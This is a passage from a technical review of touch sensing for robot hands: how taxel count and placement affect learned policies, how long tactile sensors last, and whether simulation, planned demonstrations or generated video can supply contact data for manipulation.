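The researchers also had to train the policy not to rely on any one sensor. In each training episode, they chose up to six of the hand's twelve pressure pads at random and froze their signals at 0 or 1. Without this step, the policy averaged only 0.5 rotations on the physical hand, worse than a policy with no touch sensing. The pads also responded late and sometimes missed a smooth ball sliding past, so the hand had to move more slowly.

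### Why policies still use so little touch

According to Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey, the number of taxels on touch sensors has risen about a thousandfold, but the policies that use them still mostly use on-off contact. The word "tactile" appears in 63 of the 113 papers on methods, but in only eight did a policy read a physical touch sensor on the hand. Cost is no longer a good explanation for why so few policies use touch, since DIGIT, a camera-based fingertip sensor, costs about $15 each to make in batches of a thousand, according to its developers.

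The extra detail may be unnecessary for the tasks researchers have chosen. Or it may be useful but hard to simulate, which matters because almost half of the surveyed methods train in simulation. Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Beyond Binary*. They trained an Allegro hand to insert pegs and balance a ball without a camera. In both tasks, the robot has to judge how the object in its hand is touching something else, which it can feel only indirectly.

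Their method reduces the readings from a patch of taxels to one force and one position, called the center of pressure. The position is an average of the taxels' positions pᵢ, weighted by the size of the force fᵢ at each:

p = Σᵢ ‖fᵢ‖ pᵢ / Σᵢ ‖fᵢ‖.

If two taxels 4 mm apart read 3 N and 1 N, for example, the center is 1 mm from the first.

The hand inserted pegs of six shapes in 26 of 60 trials with joint readings alone, and in 32 with on-off contact. Policies that received force and position did better than those with on-off contact on both tasks, and better than policies that received every raw taxel reading. A few well-chosen numbers can therefore be more useful than either the simplest signal or the most detailed one, at least after training in simulation.

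This method reduces the number of channels the policy receives, but the hand still needs all its taxels to calculate the center of pressure. The researchers also left out sideways force because their simulator estimated it unreliably. This omission matters because sideways deformation was among the most useful signals in Qin and colleagues' tests on a physical gripper.

### Coverage and resolution

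It is difficult to compare touch sensors on physical hands, because changing the sensors in effect creates a different robot. Chung, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Genesis*, built a simulator in which they could give the same hand many kinds of sensor. They trained its policies by teacher-student distillation, a method that 23 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey also use:

1. **Train a teacher.** A policy learns the task by reinforcement learning in simulation. It receives information that a physical robot could not measure directly, such as the object's exact position and speed.
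2. **Limit the student's inputs.** A second policy, the student, receives only what a robot could sense, which here means joint readings and touch, plus the target orientation where the task has one.
3. **Train the student to copy the teacher.** The student attempts the task in simulation. At each step, a program calculates what the teacher would have done and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

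In symbols, training minimizes the average of

‖π_S(o₁, …, oₜ) − π_T(sₜ)‖²,

where π_S is the student, o₁ to oₜ are its observations so far, π_T is the teacher and sₜ is the true state of the simulation. This is imitation learning with a simulated expert in place of a human operator.

Chung and colleagues compared eight kinds of touch signal, from on-off contact to force and torque at every taxel, on three tasks: rotating an object on the palm, turning an object to a target orientation with several fingers, and spinning a screwdriver. On all three, even the simplest signal worked better than joint readings alone. Force and torque at every taxel was the best general choice, but the ranking depended on the task. In palm rotation, a proximity sensor did slightly better because it detected the object before the thumb reached it. With the screwdriver, all the signals performed similarly, and no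 student policy matched the teacher policy.

The placement of the taxels mattered more than what they measured. In palm rotation, students with sensors only on the fingertips did much worse than those with sensors across the whole hand. Resolution also mattered less than placement. The researchers tried 90, 199 and 667 taxels on a simulated XHand1, a five-fingered hand, and concluded that about 200 were enough. They recommend covering the palm and the lower parts of the fingers before upgrading the fingertip sensors, the opposite of what most commercial hand makers do.

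The comparison between fingertips and the whole hand used only palm rotation, where the object rests on the palm, so the task favors palm sensors. At the middle resolution, the whole-hand layout also had about twice as many taxels as the fingertip layout (199 and 100). The extra taxels probably explain little of the difference in results, because resolution otherwise mattered little.

The test on a physical XHand1 could not check the result about sensor coverage, because that hand has touch sensors only on its fingertips. The policy used one combined signal from each fingertip and managed one or two rotations before dropping the object. Student policies with the same limited signals had done about as well in simulation. The simulator was therefore accurate for a poor sensor layout, but nobody has tested its prediction for the better one.

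### Choosing taxels from contact records

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Which Taxels, Not How Many*, asked whether even 200 taxels are necessary if they are in the right places. They simulated palm rotation on the XHand1 using the thumb, middle finger and palm, and spread 2,000 candidate taxels evenly over those parts. Each taxel reported force and torque in six channels. All students had the same teacher and training, and only the choice of taxels changed.

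To choose the taxels, the researchers ran the finished teacher and recorded when each of the 2,000 candidates registered contact. The teacher had no touch input, so its movements did not depend on where the sensors were. The researchers then selected taxels from these records by several rules, including these two:

- **Most contact.** Keep the taxels that registered contact most often.
- **Contact cover.** Choose taxels one at a time. Each time, add the one that detects the most contacts missed by the taxels already chosen on the same segment of the hand.

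Suppose taxel A registers contact at moments 1 to 6, taxel B at moments 1 to 5, and taxel C at moments 7 and 8. If only two can be kept, the first rule keeps A and B, which together detect contact at six of the eight moments. The second rule keeps A and C, which together detect contact at all eight.

The table gives success rates in palm rotation, averaged over three training runs with 1,024 attempts each.

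| Number of taxels | Spread evenly | Most contact | Contact cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| 25 | 12.4% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 27.5% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| 100 | 51.4% | 56.6% | 55.7% |
| 300 | 56.2% | 58.0% | 59.4% |

Students without touch never succeeded. They succeeded 4.4% of the time with one force reading for each segment of the hand and 61.5% of the time with all 2,000 taxels. The teacher, which received the object's true state, succeeded 93.8% of the time.

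The 25 most-touched taxels were about as useful as 100 spread evenly. They detected 86% of the teacher's contacts, while 25 spread evenly detected only about 25%. A taxel that never touches anything supplies only zeros. Students with taxels at the least-touched sites had a 0% success rate, the same as students with no touch.

The policy also needed the location of the contact within each segment. In another test, the hand used all 2,000 taxels but the network averaged the readings within each segment, and success fell to between 19% and 33%. Reordering the readings made little difference, as long as each taxel kept its own place in the input.

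These numbers are less impressive than they sound, partly because Kim and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the hand rotated the object a quarter turn within ten seconds without dropping it. Their 25 taxels also had six channels each, for a total of 150, more than nine times as many as Yin and colleagues' 16 on-off sensors. Kim and colleagues did not test whether on-off contact at the same 25 sites would be enough.

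Adding taxels also did little to close the gap with the teacher, which still scored 32 points higher than the student with 2,000 taxels. Some of the information the teacher receives, such as the object's exact orientation, may be hard to infer by touch, and a camera might supply it. The training method could also contribute to the gap. The teacher is always given the object's location and doesn't need to feel around for it, so a student that copies the teacher gets no examples of searching by touch.

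### Why grasping gave different results

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on two other simulated hands, the Sharpa and the Allegro. Each hand had to pick up an object and hold it while the simulator pushed the object with forces of 1 to 2 N. The table gives the share of time the object stayed up after the hand lifted it.

| Touch input | Sharpa | Allegro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 22.9% |
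| 25 taxels, spread evenly | 15.9% | 39.5% |
| 25 taxels, most contact | 22.3% | 22.8% |
| 25 taxels, contact cover | 27.9% | 45.5% |
| 300 taxels, spread evenly | 42.6% | 57.0% |
| 300 taxels, most contact | 27.0% | 57.2% |
| 300 taxels, contact cover | 57.0% | 72.2% |
| Teacher (true state, no touch) | 96.0% | 93.0% |

Choosing the most-touched taxels worked well for palm rotation but poorly here. On the Allegro, using the 25 most-touched taxels was no better than using none. The contact records suggest that this is because contact was more concentrated in palm rotation, where the 100 most-touched taxels accounted for 73.5% of all contact readings and were on only three of the six segments in use. On the Sharpa, the top 100 accounted for just 38.3%. On the Allegro, they accounted for 66% but were spread over four fingers.

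A grasp depends on several fingers. If a developer puts most of the sensors at the spots that touch objects most often, some fingers may have too few for the policy to detect when they lose their hold. The contact-cover rule avoids much of this problem because it favors taxels that detect contacts the others miss.

Small numbers of taxels also worked much less well for grasping. With contact cover, going from 25 to 300 taxels doubled the Sharpa's score and raised the Allegro's by more than half. Results on the Sharpa varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The overall pattern still shows that "25 taxels are enough" applies only to one task on one hand.

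A general-purpose hand would need sensors at every site that matters for any of its tasks, including tasks its designers have not thought of. In practice, designers often rely on judgment to place them. For *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing dexterous policies, Cheng, Mao and colleagues gave each hand 123 touch sensors (taxels) and divided them among the fingers according to contact area and each finger's role.

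### Soft objects

A rigid object touches a hand in much the same places throughout a grasp, but a sponge spreads against the fingers as they squeeze it. Kwon, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Humanoid Visual-Tactile-Action Dataset for Contact-Rich Manipulation* that soft objects therefore need dense sensing. They teleoperated a humanoid with 1,062 touch sensors on each hand to handle a towel and a sponge with either strong or weak pressure.

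When the researchers plotted the touch readings so that similar ones appeared close together, the four conditions formed separate groups. After they reduced the 2,124 sensors to 42, the groups were no longer clearly distinct, so the sparse readings had evidently lost some information about pressure.

However, policies trained on dense and sparse readings had similar errors when predicting the operator's actions. Kwon and colleagues suspect that current training methods cannot make good use of so many noisy signals. The 42 sensors may also have been enough, because a policy needs only the information that affects what it should do next. The comparison does not settle this, since it measured prediction errors and not how often each policy handled the sponge successfully.

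SimpleTouch, the method from the previous section that adds touch to a pretrained model, is better evidence that detail can help. It succeeded more often when it received both details from each part of the touch image and an overall summary. The tasks included fitting a tube and inserting an object into a hole, where a small tilt changes the pattern of contact on the fingertip.

### What fewer channels save

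A hand with fewer touch sensors, or taxels, needs fewer wires, less readout equipment, and less computing. Kim and colleagues found that their simulation ran 5.3 times as fast with 100 taxels as with their full setup of 2,000, and used 1.9 GB of memory instead of 12.4 GB. Some of the improvement came from removing empty values that padded the full input. Without the padding, the simulation was about 3.5 times as fast with 100 taxels as with 2,000.

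None of this shows that a robot needs fewer hours of physical interaction. In palm rotation, every student had the same amount of practice, whether it had 10 taxels or 2,000. The study's training settings give the total:

3,000 rounds × 24 steps × 2,048 simulated hands ≈ 147 million steps.

At 25 milliseconds a step, that is about 1,000 hours of simulated handling. The teacher had already practiced for about 27,000 hours, or three continuous years. The results show how well students performed after 1,000 hours, but not whether a student with fewer taxels could have learned as much in 100 hours. Chung and colleagues did not measure this either.

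Fewer channels might reduce the data a robot needs, because a policy with fewer inputs has fewer accidental patterns to memorize. This could matter when a developer has only 50 demonstrations. But if the missing taxels carried useful information, more demonstrations could not replace it. A developer could test this by training policies with 25, 100 and 2,000 taxels on 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of handling, then comparing how many hours each needs to reach the same success rate. *Evo-DexBench* reports a saving in demonstrations that came from adding data on related tasks, not from using fewer channels. With 200 demonstrations of related tasks, a policy needed only 8 demonstrations of a new task to do as well as it did with 16 to 32 demonstrations of the new task alone.

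On-off signals could also ease the data shortage by letting developers pool recordings from different sensors more easily, because "contact" and "no contact" mean roughly the same thing on any sensor. But these signals don't record force, so the dry cup and the wet cup, which need different grips, would both register only as contact.

Choosing good sites also requires collecting contact records first. Kim and colleagues got theirs from a teacher that could already do the task in simulation. For a task that nobody can simulate well, a developer would need records from people or from a robot hand densely covered with sensors. Kim and colleagues suggest human demonstrations could work, and a glove like the one used for HumanTouch could record them. The sites might still need adjusting, because a robot's fingers are shaped differently from a person's and may touch an object in different places.

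Contacts recorded in simulation can also differ slightly from those on a physical hand. Deshmukh and colleagues placed their sensors where a simulated hand made the most contact. On the physical hand, the middle and ring fingers again made the most contact, but the contacts were closer to the base of the fingers. A large pressure pad can still detect a contact a few millimeters from the expected place, while a tiny taxel may miss it. Kim and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and did not examine sensor noise or drift.

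### How long the sensors last

A touch sensor is useful for data collection only if it lasts. *ORCA* (2025), which introduces a low-cost robot hand with on-off sensors in its fingertips, reports that the silicone skin deteriorated on two fingertips after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and the sensor wires snapped on three after about 4,500 to 7,000. Ambi's sorting machines handle a little over 500 packages an hour. At that rate, the skin would start to fail within four to eight hours.

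Simple sensors also lose sensitivity as they wear. Abuelsamen notes that a new ORCA fingertip could detect a force as small as 0.05 N, while a worn one needed 6.38 N. A robot with the worn fingertip could hold either of the two cups with the minimum force needed without detecting contact.

The soft surface of camera-based sensors also wears out. The review *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) warns that wear can make a sensor's calibration inaccurate without any obvious sign, so its estimates of force and slip gradually become unreliable. The review calls for standard endurance tests, which the field lacks.

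In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026) developed two such tests for their design. One test held the sensor against a rotating sanding drum. The other pressed it 45 times a minute with a force of 39.2 N, more than ten times what each finger needs to hold the dry cup. They protected the sensor's soft gel with a polyurethane film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, and put the surface in a cartridge that snaps on and off without rewiring.

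| Sensor | Sanding | Repeated pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial sensors | Film broke after 24–30 seconds | Film first broke after 25–35 minutes |
| New fingertip | Film broke after 2–3 hours | All nine still usable after 5–8 days |

Five days of nonstop pressing is about 324,000 presses, compared with roughly 1,100 to 1,600 for the commercial sensors. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it sets the first break in one film against the continued usability of the other. Cottrell and colleagues also caution that their tests do not predict how long a sensor would last on a working robot. Still, the results are good evidence that developers can make sensors less fragile through engineering, even if Newman was right in September that nobody had yet made the densest fingertip sensors tough enough for heavy use.

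Wear also affects how many taxels a hand should have. If each taxel had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, a hand with 16 would lose at least one in about 15% of weeks (1 − 0.99¹⁶), while a hand with 2,000 would lose about 20 every week. The hand with 2,000 would need more repairs, but losing one taxel matters less where a neighbor detects the same contacts. Careful placement can provide such backup even with few taxels. When Kim and colleagues chose the 25 most-touched taxels for palm rotation, a taxel's nearest chosen neighbor also detected about 96% of its contacts. The figure was 76% with the contact-cover rule and 8% with 25 taxels spread evenly. They did not test whether a policy keeps working after a taxel fails. A policy can still rely too heavily on one sensor, as Deshmukh and colleagues found before they began training with faulty sensors.

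## Whether simulation and generated demonstrations can supply contact data

Simulated touch sensors don't wear out, and a computer can run thousands of simulated hands at once. If skills learned this way work on physical robots, developers could get much of their contact data without collecting it by hand. They make synthetic data in three main ways:

- **Practice in a physics simulator.** A policy attempts a task many times in simulation and learns from a program that rewards success.
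- **Planned demonstrations.** A motion planner, which knows the exact shape and position of every simulated object, calculates how to do the task. A policy then imitates the result.
- **Generated video.** A video model produces film of a robot doing a task, and a second model estimates which actions would have caused the movements in it.

Simulators and planners calculate contact from equations of physics. A video model reproduces only what contact looked like in its training footage.

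### Goldberg's objection

Goldberg (2025) writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. During manipulation, the edges and surfaces in contact keep changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic surface variations. All of this is hard to measure and model, so a simulation can look realistic and still be physically wrong. He writes that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

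The sim-to-real gap comes from a mismatch between what happens next in the simulator and in reality. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* expresses it in two equations:

simulated next state = f_sim(xₜ, uₜ, e)
real next state = f_real(xₜ, uₜ)

Here xₜ is the current state, uₜ is the robot's command, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as an object's mass. Each state is the starting point for the next, so small errors can accumulate. A walking robot can often correct an error with its next step, but a robot hand can't undo dropping a glass.

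### Soccer and whole-body movement

Skild's S1 model learned to play soccer, a recent example of the kind of skill Goldberg thinks simulation can teach. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), S1 first practiced dribbling and kicking drills, each with its own reward and a human movement as a reference. It then played against recent versions of itself for more than 140 simulated years, with the objective of scoring goals. Skild reports that the policy can now control a physical humanoid in play against people and other robots.

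The 140 years of soccer practice come to about 1.2 million hours, as much as the largest collections of human video. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* argues that robot models need trillions of examples and that real-world collection cannot supply them in the near future. S1 sets its joint angles 50 times a second, so if each setting counts as an example, the soccer practice supplied about 220 billion.

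Skild has not yet published how it transferred the policy to the physical robot. The result is also less surprising than the number of years suggests, because *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already described a miniature humanoid that learned to play one-on-one soccer. Both robots had to balance, run and kick. A kick is a brief contact, and the robot can run after the ball if it rolls a little too far. Soccer therefore provides little evidence about fingers, which have to maintain several contacts at once with the right force.

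### How simulators approximate contact

Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, trained policies for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. The hand has 120 touch-sensing points on each fingertip. For each point, their simulator works out contact in three steps:

1. It finds the nearest point on the object's surface and draws an arrow v from there to the sensing point.
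2. It compares v with n, an arrow pointing straight out of the object. If v · n < 0, the sensing point is inside the object, which counts as contact.
3. It treats the fingertip's rubber as a spring and calculates the force as f = k·d, where d is the depth of the overlap and k is the stiffness.

The program then adds up the forces on each fingertip and calculates their center of pressure, as Pan and colleagues' method does.

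Small errors in the position of a simulated surface can cause large errors in the calculated grip. Under the spring formula, with an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 N/m, an overlap of 0.3 mm produces 3 N, about the minimum grip each finger needs on the dry cup. If the simulated surface is 0.3 mm out of place, the calculated grip could be zero or twice what it should be.

The method also omits sideways force and slip, a limitation Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Other simulators calculate sideways movement, but only roughly. After Chung and colleagues tuned theirs to match a physical camera-based sensor, the relative error in the pad's movement was still 17% for dragging and 33% for pressing.

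Reinforcement learning can make errors in simulated contact worse, because it rewards a policy for anything that works in the simulator. Policies that learn to pick objects up from a table often exploit unrealistic friction, for example by balancing an object in a two-finger pinch that fails on a physical hand. Dong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by turning the hand palm up and dropping objects into it. The policy learned to catch them with several fingers, which produced sturdier grasps.

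### Randomizing the physics

Developers rarely know an object's exact friction or weight, so they vary these settings during training. This is called domain randomization. In each attempt, the simulator draws its settings e from a range p(e), and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximize over π: E[J(π, e)], with e drawn from p(e),

where J is the total reward. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, developers commonly randomize masses, shapes, friction, motor delays, sensor noise, lighting and camera positions. They hope that reality falls somewhere within the range.

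Pan and colleagues used fairly narrow ranges for inserting pegs, with the peg's weight between 30 and 40 grams and its coefficient of static friction between 0.2 and 0.4. For balancing a ball, they varied the weight more, from 50 to 250 grams. They also shifted some touch positions by up to a millimeter and delayed touch readings by 50 to 100 milliseconds, so that the policy would not depend on perfect sensors.

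According to *Visual Dexterity* (2022), a study of turning objects within a robot hand, too much randomization can make a policy overly cautious. In the cup example, each finger must press with at least 2.94/(2μ) newtons. If μ ranges from 0.25 to 0.5 in training, a policy that can't sense slip has to use 5.9 N every time. If the range extends down to 0.1, it has to use 14.7 N, which is five times what the dry cup needs and perhaps enough to crush a paper cup. A policy with touch sensing can handle a wider range because it can start gently and squeeze harder when the cup slips.

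Randomization also works only for properties that the simulator includes. If the simulated sensors don't measure sideways force, a policy can't learn to use it, however widely the developer varies the friction. So developers also measure their robots. Dong and colleagues applied a range of forces to the physical hand's fingertips to measure how each joint's motor current relates to force, then did the same in simulation to match the two. They also randomized the play in the gears and the drop in motor strength at high speed. Their policies were trained without recordings of real tasks, but still depended on physical measurements.

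Softer hardware can absorb some of the remaining error. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a "last centimeter gap", in which small errors in position or contact cause a robot to fail even after randomization. Hughes's policy learned to pick things up in a rigid simulation, then ran unchanged on rigid and flexible grippers. With the table 6 mm higher than expected, the flexible gripper lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%, compared with 36.7% and 53.3% for the rigid gripper.

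### Hands and assembly

Dong and colleagues taught their robot hand to grip with a requested amount of force and to rotate a cube. The physical hand's grip force rose roughly in proportion to the amount requested. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to control force in simulation, though it doesn't show how often the hand would handle a fragile object safely.

The cube test measured how many consecutive quarter turns the hand completed before it failed. The researchers trained a separate policy for each combination of inputs and ran each policy ten times on the physical hand.

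| What the policy received | Average quarter turns in a row |
|---|---|
| Contact position, contact force and the cube's orientation | 25.1 |
| The same, without orientation | 11.2 |
| Orientation and an unweighted contact position, without force | 7.5 |
| Orientation, without touch | 1.1 |

Simulated touch was accurate enough to be useful on the physical hand. However, the orientation readings came from a sensor inside the cube, and ordinary objects don't have one. The results were also sensitive to details unrelated to touch. Expressing the cube's orientation in another mathematical form reduced the average from 25.1 to 2.9.

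Assembly requires more precision. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trained up to about a million simulated robots at once on tasks such as threading a nut onto a bolt, which takes about 6.5 turns. It used no demonstrations and the same simple reward for every assembly task. Some attempts started with the part already in the gripper or close to its destination, so the policy could learn the final contact without first learning the approach.

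The main improvement was to choose starting positions according to the policy's recent success rate p from each one. The chance of drawing a position is roughly proportional to the fourth root of p(1 − p), plus a small allowance for positions the policy always or never solves. A position it solves half the time comes up about seven times as often as one it never solves. This applies Levine's point about learning from tasks a robot can almost do. With this method, a robot arm in simulation threaded the nut in 70% of attempts, compared with 6% when the program drew starting positions evenly.

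The researchers then trained camera-based policies to copy the simulated ones. On a physical arm, these policies threaded a nut, inserted a rod and meshed a gear without any real-world training data. These parts are rigid and have known shapes, which suits simulation. But the tasks are contact-rich and have tight tolerances, so the result counts against a general claim that simulation fails at manipulation.

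A month earlier, Paxton (2026) wrote in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* that reinforcement learning "has yet to deliver strong results" for manipulation, because tasks are hard to simulate accurately. This now seems too pessimistic for rigid parts, though it remains plausible for cloth, food, cables and other things that change shape.

### Planned demonstrations

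People find it hard to teleoperate several robot fingers at once, or to move a large object with a robot's whole arms. In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a computer produce demonstrations of two such tasks instead. In one, two robot arms rotated a 60 cm wide cylinder by 180 degrees. In the other, a four-fingered hand turned a 6 cm cube to a requested orientation.

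They made the training data as follows:

1. **Plan a movement.** The planner looks for the command a that brings the object's next position q₊ closest to the desired position q_des, by minimizing ½‖q₊ − q_des‖² within the robot's limits. It uses a simplified version of contact in which forces change gradually, because abrupt changes make the calculation much harder.
2. **Change the grip.** When a joint reaches its limit, the planner chooses a new way to hold the object and continues.
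3. **Run the plan in a full simulator.** The simplified contact is inaccurate, so the researchers record what the plan does under more realistic physics.
4. **Relabel the goal.** If the object ends up somewhere unintended, the program records that place as the goal. A plan that missed its target becomes a correct example of how to reach a different one.

The planner mattered more than the number of demonstrations. One common type picks random intermediate positions, so it often takes a roundabout route and may change grip at almost any point. The researchers compared it with a "greedy" planner that always moves the cylinder toward its goal and changes grip only when necessary. The table gives simulated success rates for policies trained on each planner's demonstrations.

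| Number of demonstrations | Random exploration | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

A hundred consistent demonstrations were more useful than 5,000 varied ones. If demonstrations turn the cylinder in opposite directions in nearly identical situations, the policy needs many more examples to learn either movement well. Variety helped in the human-video studies, but those datasets varied the places and objects, while the random planner varied the response to the same situation.

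The greedy method could not solve the harder cube task, so a planner generated those demonstrations by connecting 24 standard orientations with a small set of prepared movements. This also kept the demonstrations fairly consistent.

| Task | Simulation (100 trials) | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the cylinder | 99% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Turn the cube, easier goals | 82% | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
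| Turn the cube to any orientation | 68% | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |

The physical cylinder was 0.25 kg heavier than the 1 kg simulated one, a centimeter narrower, and not perfectly round. Zhu and colleagues had not randomized friction or shape. The policy still worked, which shows that some contact-rich tasks tolerate much larger errors than the glass of water in Goldberg's example. The test was lenient, though, since the cylinder could end up nearly 10 cm from its target and still count as a success. For the cube, the limits were 3 cm and 23 degrees.

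Neither policy used touch. A motion-capture system tracked the objects, so the robots always had precise object positions, which a camera in a home might not provide. When the cube landed in a position missing from the demonstrations, the hand often could not recover, and this happened more on the physical robot than in simulation. The researchers say that planners cannot yet handle soft hands or objects that deform. They suggest pretraining on simulated data and post-training on real data.

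### Generated video

A video model can show cloth folding or water spreading without solving equations for either. NVIDIA's DreamGen, which Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, introduced, turns such video into training data:

1. **Adapt a video model.** The researchers fine-tune it on teleoperated recordings of the robot, so that it generates film of that robot moving plausibly.
2. **Generate demonstrations.** They give the model a starting picture and a written instruction, and it produces video of the robot carrying out the task.
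3. **Estimate the actions.** An inverse dynamics model, trained on teleoperated recordings, receives two frames and predicts the actions between them.
4. **Train the policy.** The policy learns from the generated frames and estimated actions.

One study used 2,884 teleoperated recordings of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down. A policy trained on these alone averaged 11.2% on 14 new behaviors, such as pouring water and ironing a shirt, with partial credit for steps like picking up the bottle. Training on 50 generated videos per behavior raised the average to 43.2%. In rooms where the policy had not been trained, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

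Generated video also helped when added to a few real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 per task. The average success rate rose from 37% to 46.4% on four humanoid tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a larger robot arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two tasks with a cheap arm. Some of these tasks are difficult to simulate, such as folding towels, wiping up liquid and scooping sweets.

These videos contain no force or joint readings. Jang and colleagues fill in zeros for the joint positions, so the data lacks the difference between commanded and actual position that indicates grip force in a teleoperated recording. The estimated actions can still include a useful squeeze. If operators usually closed the gripper a little too far on cups, the inverse dynamics model can learn to predict that extra closing for similar cups.

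But it cannot find out which of two identical-looking cups is wet, for the same reason that touch labels estimated from video can't. If F is the force a particular cup needs, I is its first picture and V is a video generated from that picture, then

P(F | I, V) = P(F | I).

The generated video adds no information about the force involved in handling that cup. More footage, such as the 44,000 hours of egocentric video used to train the 2026 model *DreamDojo*, can improve a model's general knowledge of how people handle things, but without force measurements it still can't supply that information.

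A physics simulator can be used to train a policy to detect when a cup is slippery, although, like a video model, it can't show whether a particular real cup is wet. It can simulate the same cup with many levels of friction and calculate how the cup slips and what the touch sensors would register at each level. The policy can then learn to tighten its grip when it senses slip. A video model could be used for this training only if its own training data included touch.

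Some newer simulation models include touch. The model in Wang, Chou and colleagues' *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* learns from robot recordings to predict how a three-dimensional scene and its touch readings will change. It runs at more than 50 frames a second and covers cloth and objects handled within the hand. Wang, Chou and colleagues warn users of their online demonstration that the cloth will look strange if the arms move somewhere the training data never covered. A model like this could generate more touch data from existing recordings, and perhaps data for similar situations, but developers would first have to record touch data.

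Practicing in a learned model also takes a lot of compute. A method by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt, which Paxton discusses, uses a large model to predict the results of the robot's actions and a small one to work out how to improve them. This may reduce the compute enough to make practice feasible, but the policy can still learn to exploit errors in the large model, just as it can exploit unrealistic friction in a conventional simulator.

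### Rebuilding real scenes

Vedder proposes a middle course he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Developers would rebuild a real scene in a conventional physics simulator, further train a pretrained policy there with reinforcement learning, and then return the policy to the robot. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win. He compares it to the reinforcement learning used to train language models on mathematics and coding, which now takes up most of their training computation.

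The analogy is weaker for contact. A program can check a sum exactly, but a simulator can reward a grip that would fail on the real object. To avoid this, the rebuilt scene needs the right weight and friction as well as the right appearance, and a video of a cup does not reveal its weight or friction.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a scene from one video. It separates the objects, generates a three-dimensional model of each and places the models in a simulator. It then uses a vision-language model to estimate the objects' mass and friction, and produces variations of the scene with different objects, layouts and tasks.

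Policies trained only on demonstrations from these scenes succeeded 99% of the time at putting a physical pot on a stove and 100% at stacking dishes. The dish-stacking policy started from π0.5, so it had already learned from real robot data, but the pot policy started from scratch. On a task that involved putting away a marker, adding some real demonstrations raised success from 60% to 92%. A policy trained on many generated tasks succeeded 29% of the time on seven new tasks on the physical robot, compared with 26% for a version of π0.5 without the simulated training.

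These policies learned by imitation, so the study tests Vedder's plan for rebuilding scenes but not the practice stage he considers essential. Stacking dishes and moving a pot are also fairly coarse tasks, in which an error in the estimated friction may matter little.

The system can also test policies before they run on a robot. Across seven tasks, the average correlation between simulated and physical success rates was 0.911. This is useful for choosing the best policy, but a high correlation does not mean the simulated success rates are accurate. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in simulation and 5%, 10% and 15% in reality, the correlation is 1 even though the simulated rates are four times the real ones.

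World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a similar system and says its robots learned complex tasks with "zero real-world training data" and then worked for hours. But the company captures demonstrations of the task when it builds the simulation, so "zero" applies only to the data used to train the policy. World Labs acknowledges that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and that simple models can't fully represent how cables, packaging and tools deform. It chooses a modeling method for each task according to what matters most for that task.

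### Which contact tasks synthetic data covers

The table summarizes the contact tasks that physical robots have done after training on synthetic data, and the real-world information each method still used.

| Contact task | Source of training data | Real information used | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip with a requested force; rotate a cube | Simulated practice | Motor and touch-sensor measurements | Dong and colleagues |
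| Thread a nut, insert a rod, mesh a gear | Simulated practice | Known shapes of the parts | *A Balanced Data Diet* |
| Turn a cylinder with two arms; turn a cube in the hand | Planned demonstrations | Object positions from motion capture | Zhu and colleagues |
| Fold towels, wipe up liquid, scoop sweets | Generated video and real demonstrations | Usually 10 to 13 demonstrations per task, plus recordings to adapt the video model | Jang and colleagues |

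Simulation has done best with rigid objects of known shape, including in some tasks that require precise contact. Generated video has also worked for soft materials, but mostly in tasks that tolerate a range of forces. None of these studies shows a many-fingered hand learning from synthetic data alone to handle unfamiliar soft objects that look alike but need different forces. None shows a robot reaching into a bag and identifying its contents by feel, which Brooks considers a basic test of dexterity.

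Researchers could settle much of the dispute by measuring how many real demonstrations an hour of simulation replaces. They would choose two tasks with rigid objects, such as inserting a peg and threading a nut, and two with soft ones, such as squeezing a sponge to a set pressure and plugging in a flexible cable. For each task, they would train some policies on 10, 30, 100 and 300 physical demonstrations with touch data, and others only in simulation for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours. They would then test every policy on the same physical robot, using objects that look alike but differ in weight, stiffness and friction.

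If the policies trained in simulation matched those trained on 300 demonstrations, simulation would be an adequate source of contact data for that task. If more practice kept improving them in the simulator but not on the physical robot, Goldberg would be right that errors in the simulated physics were the limit. The result could well differ between the peg and the sponge.
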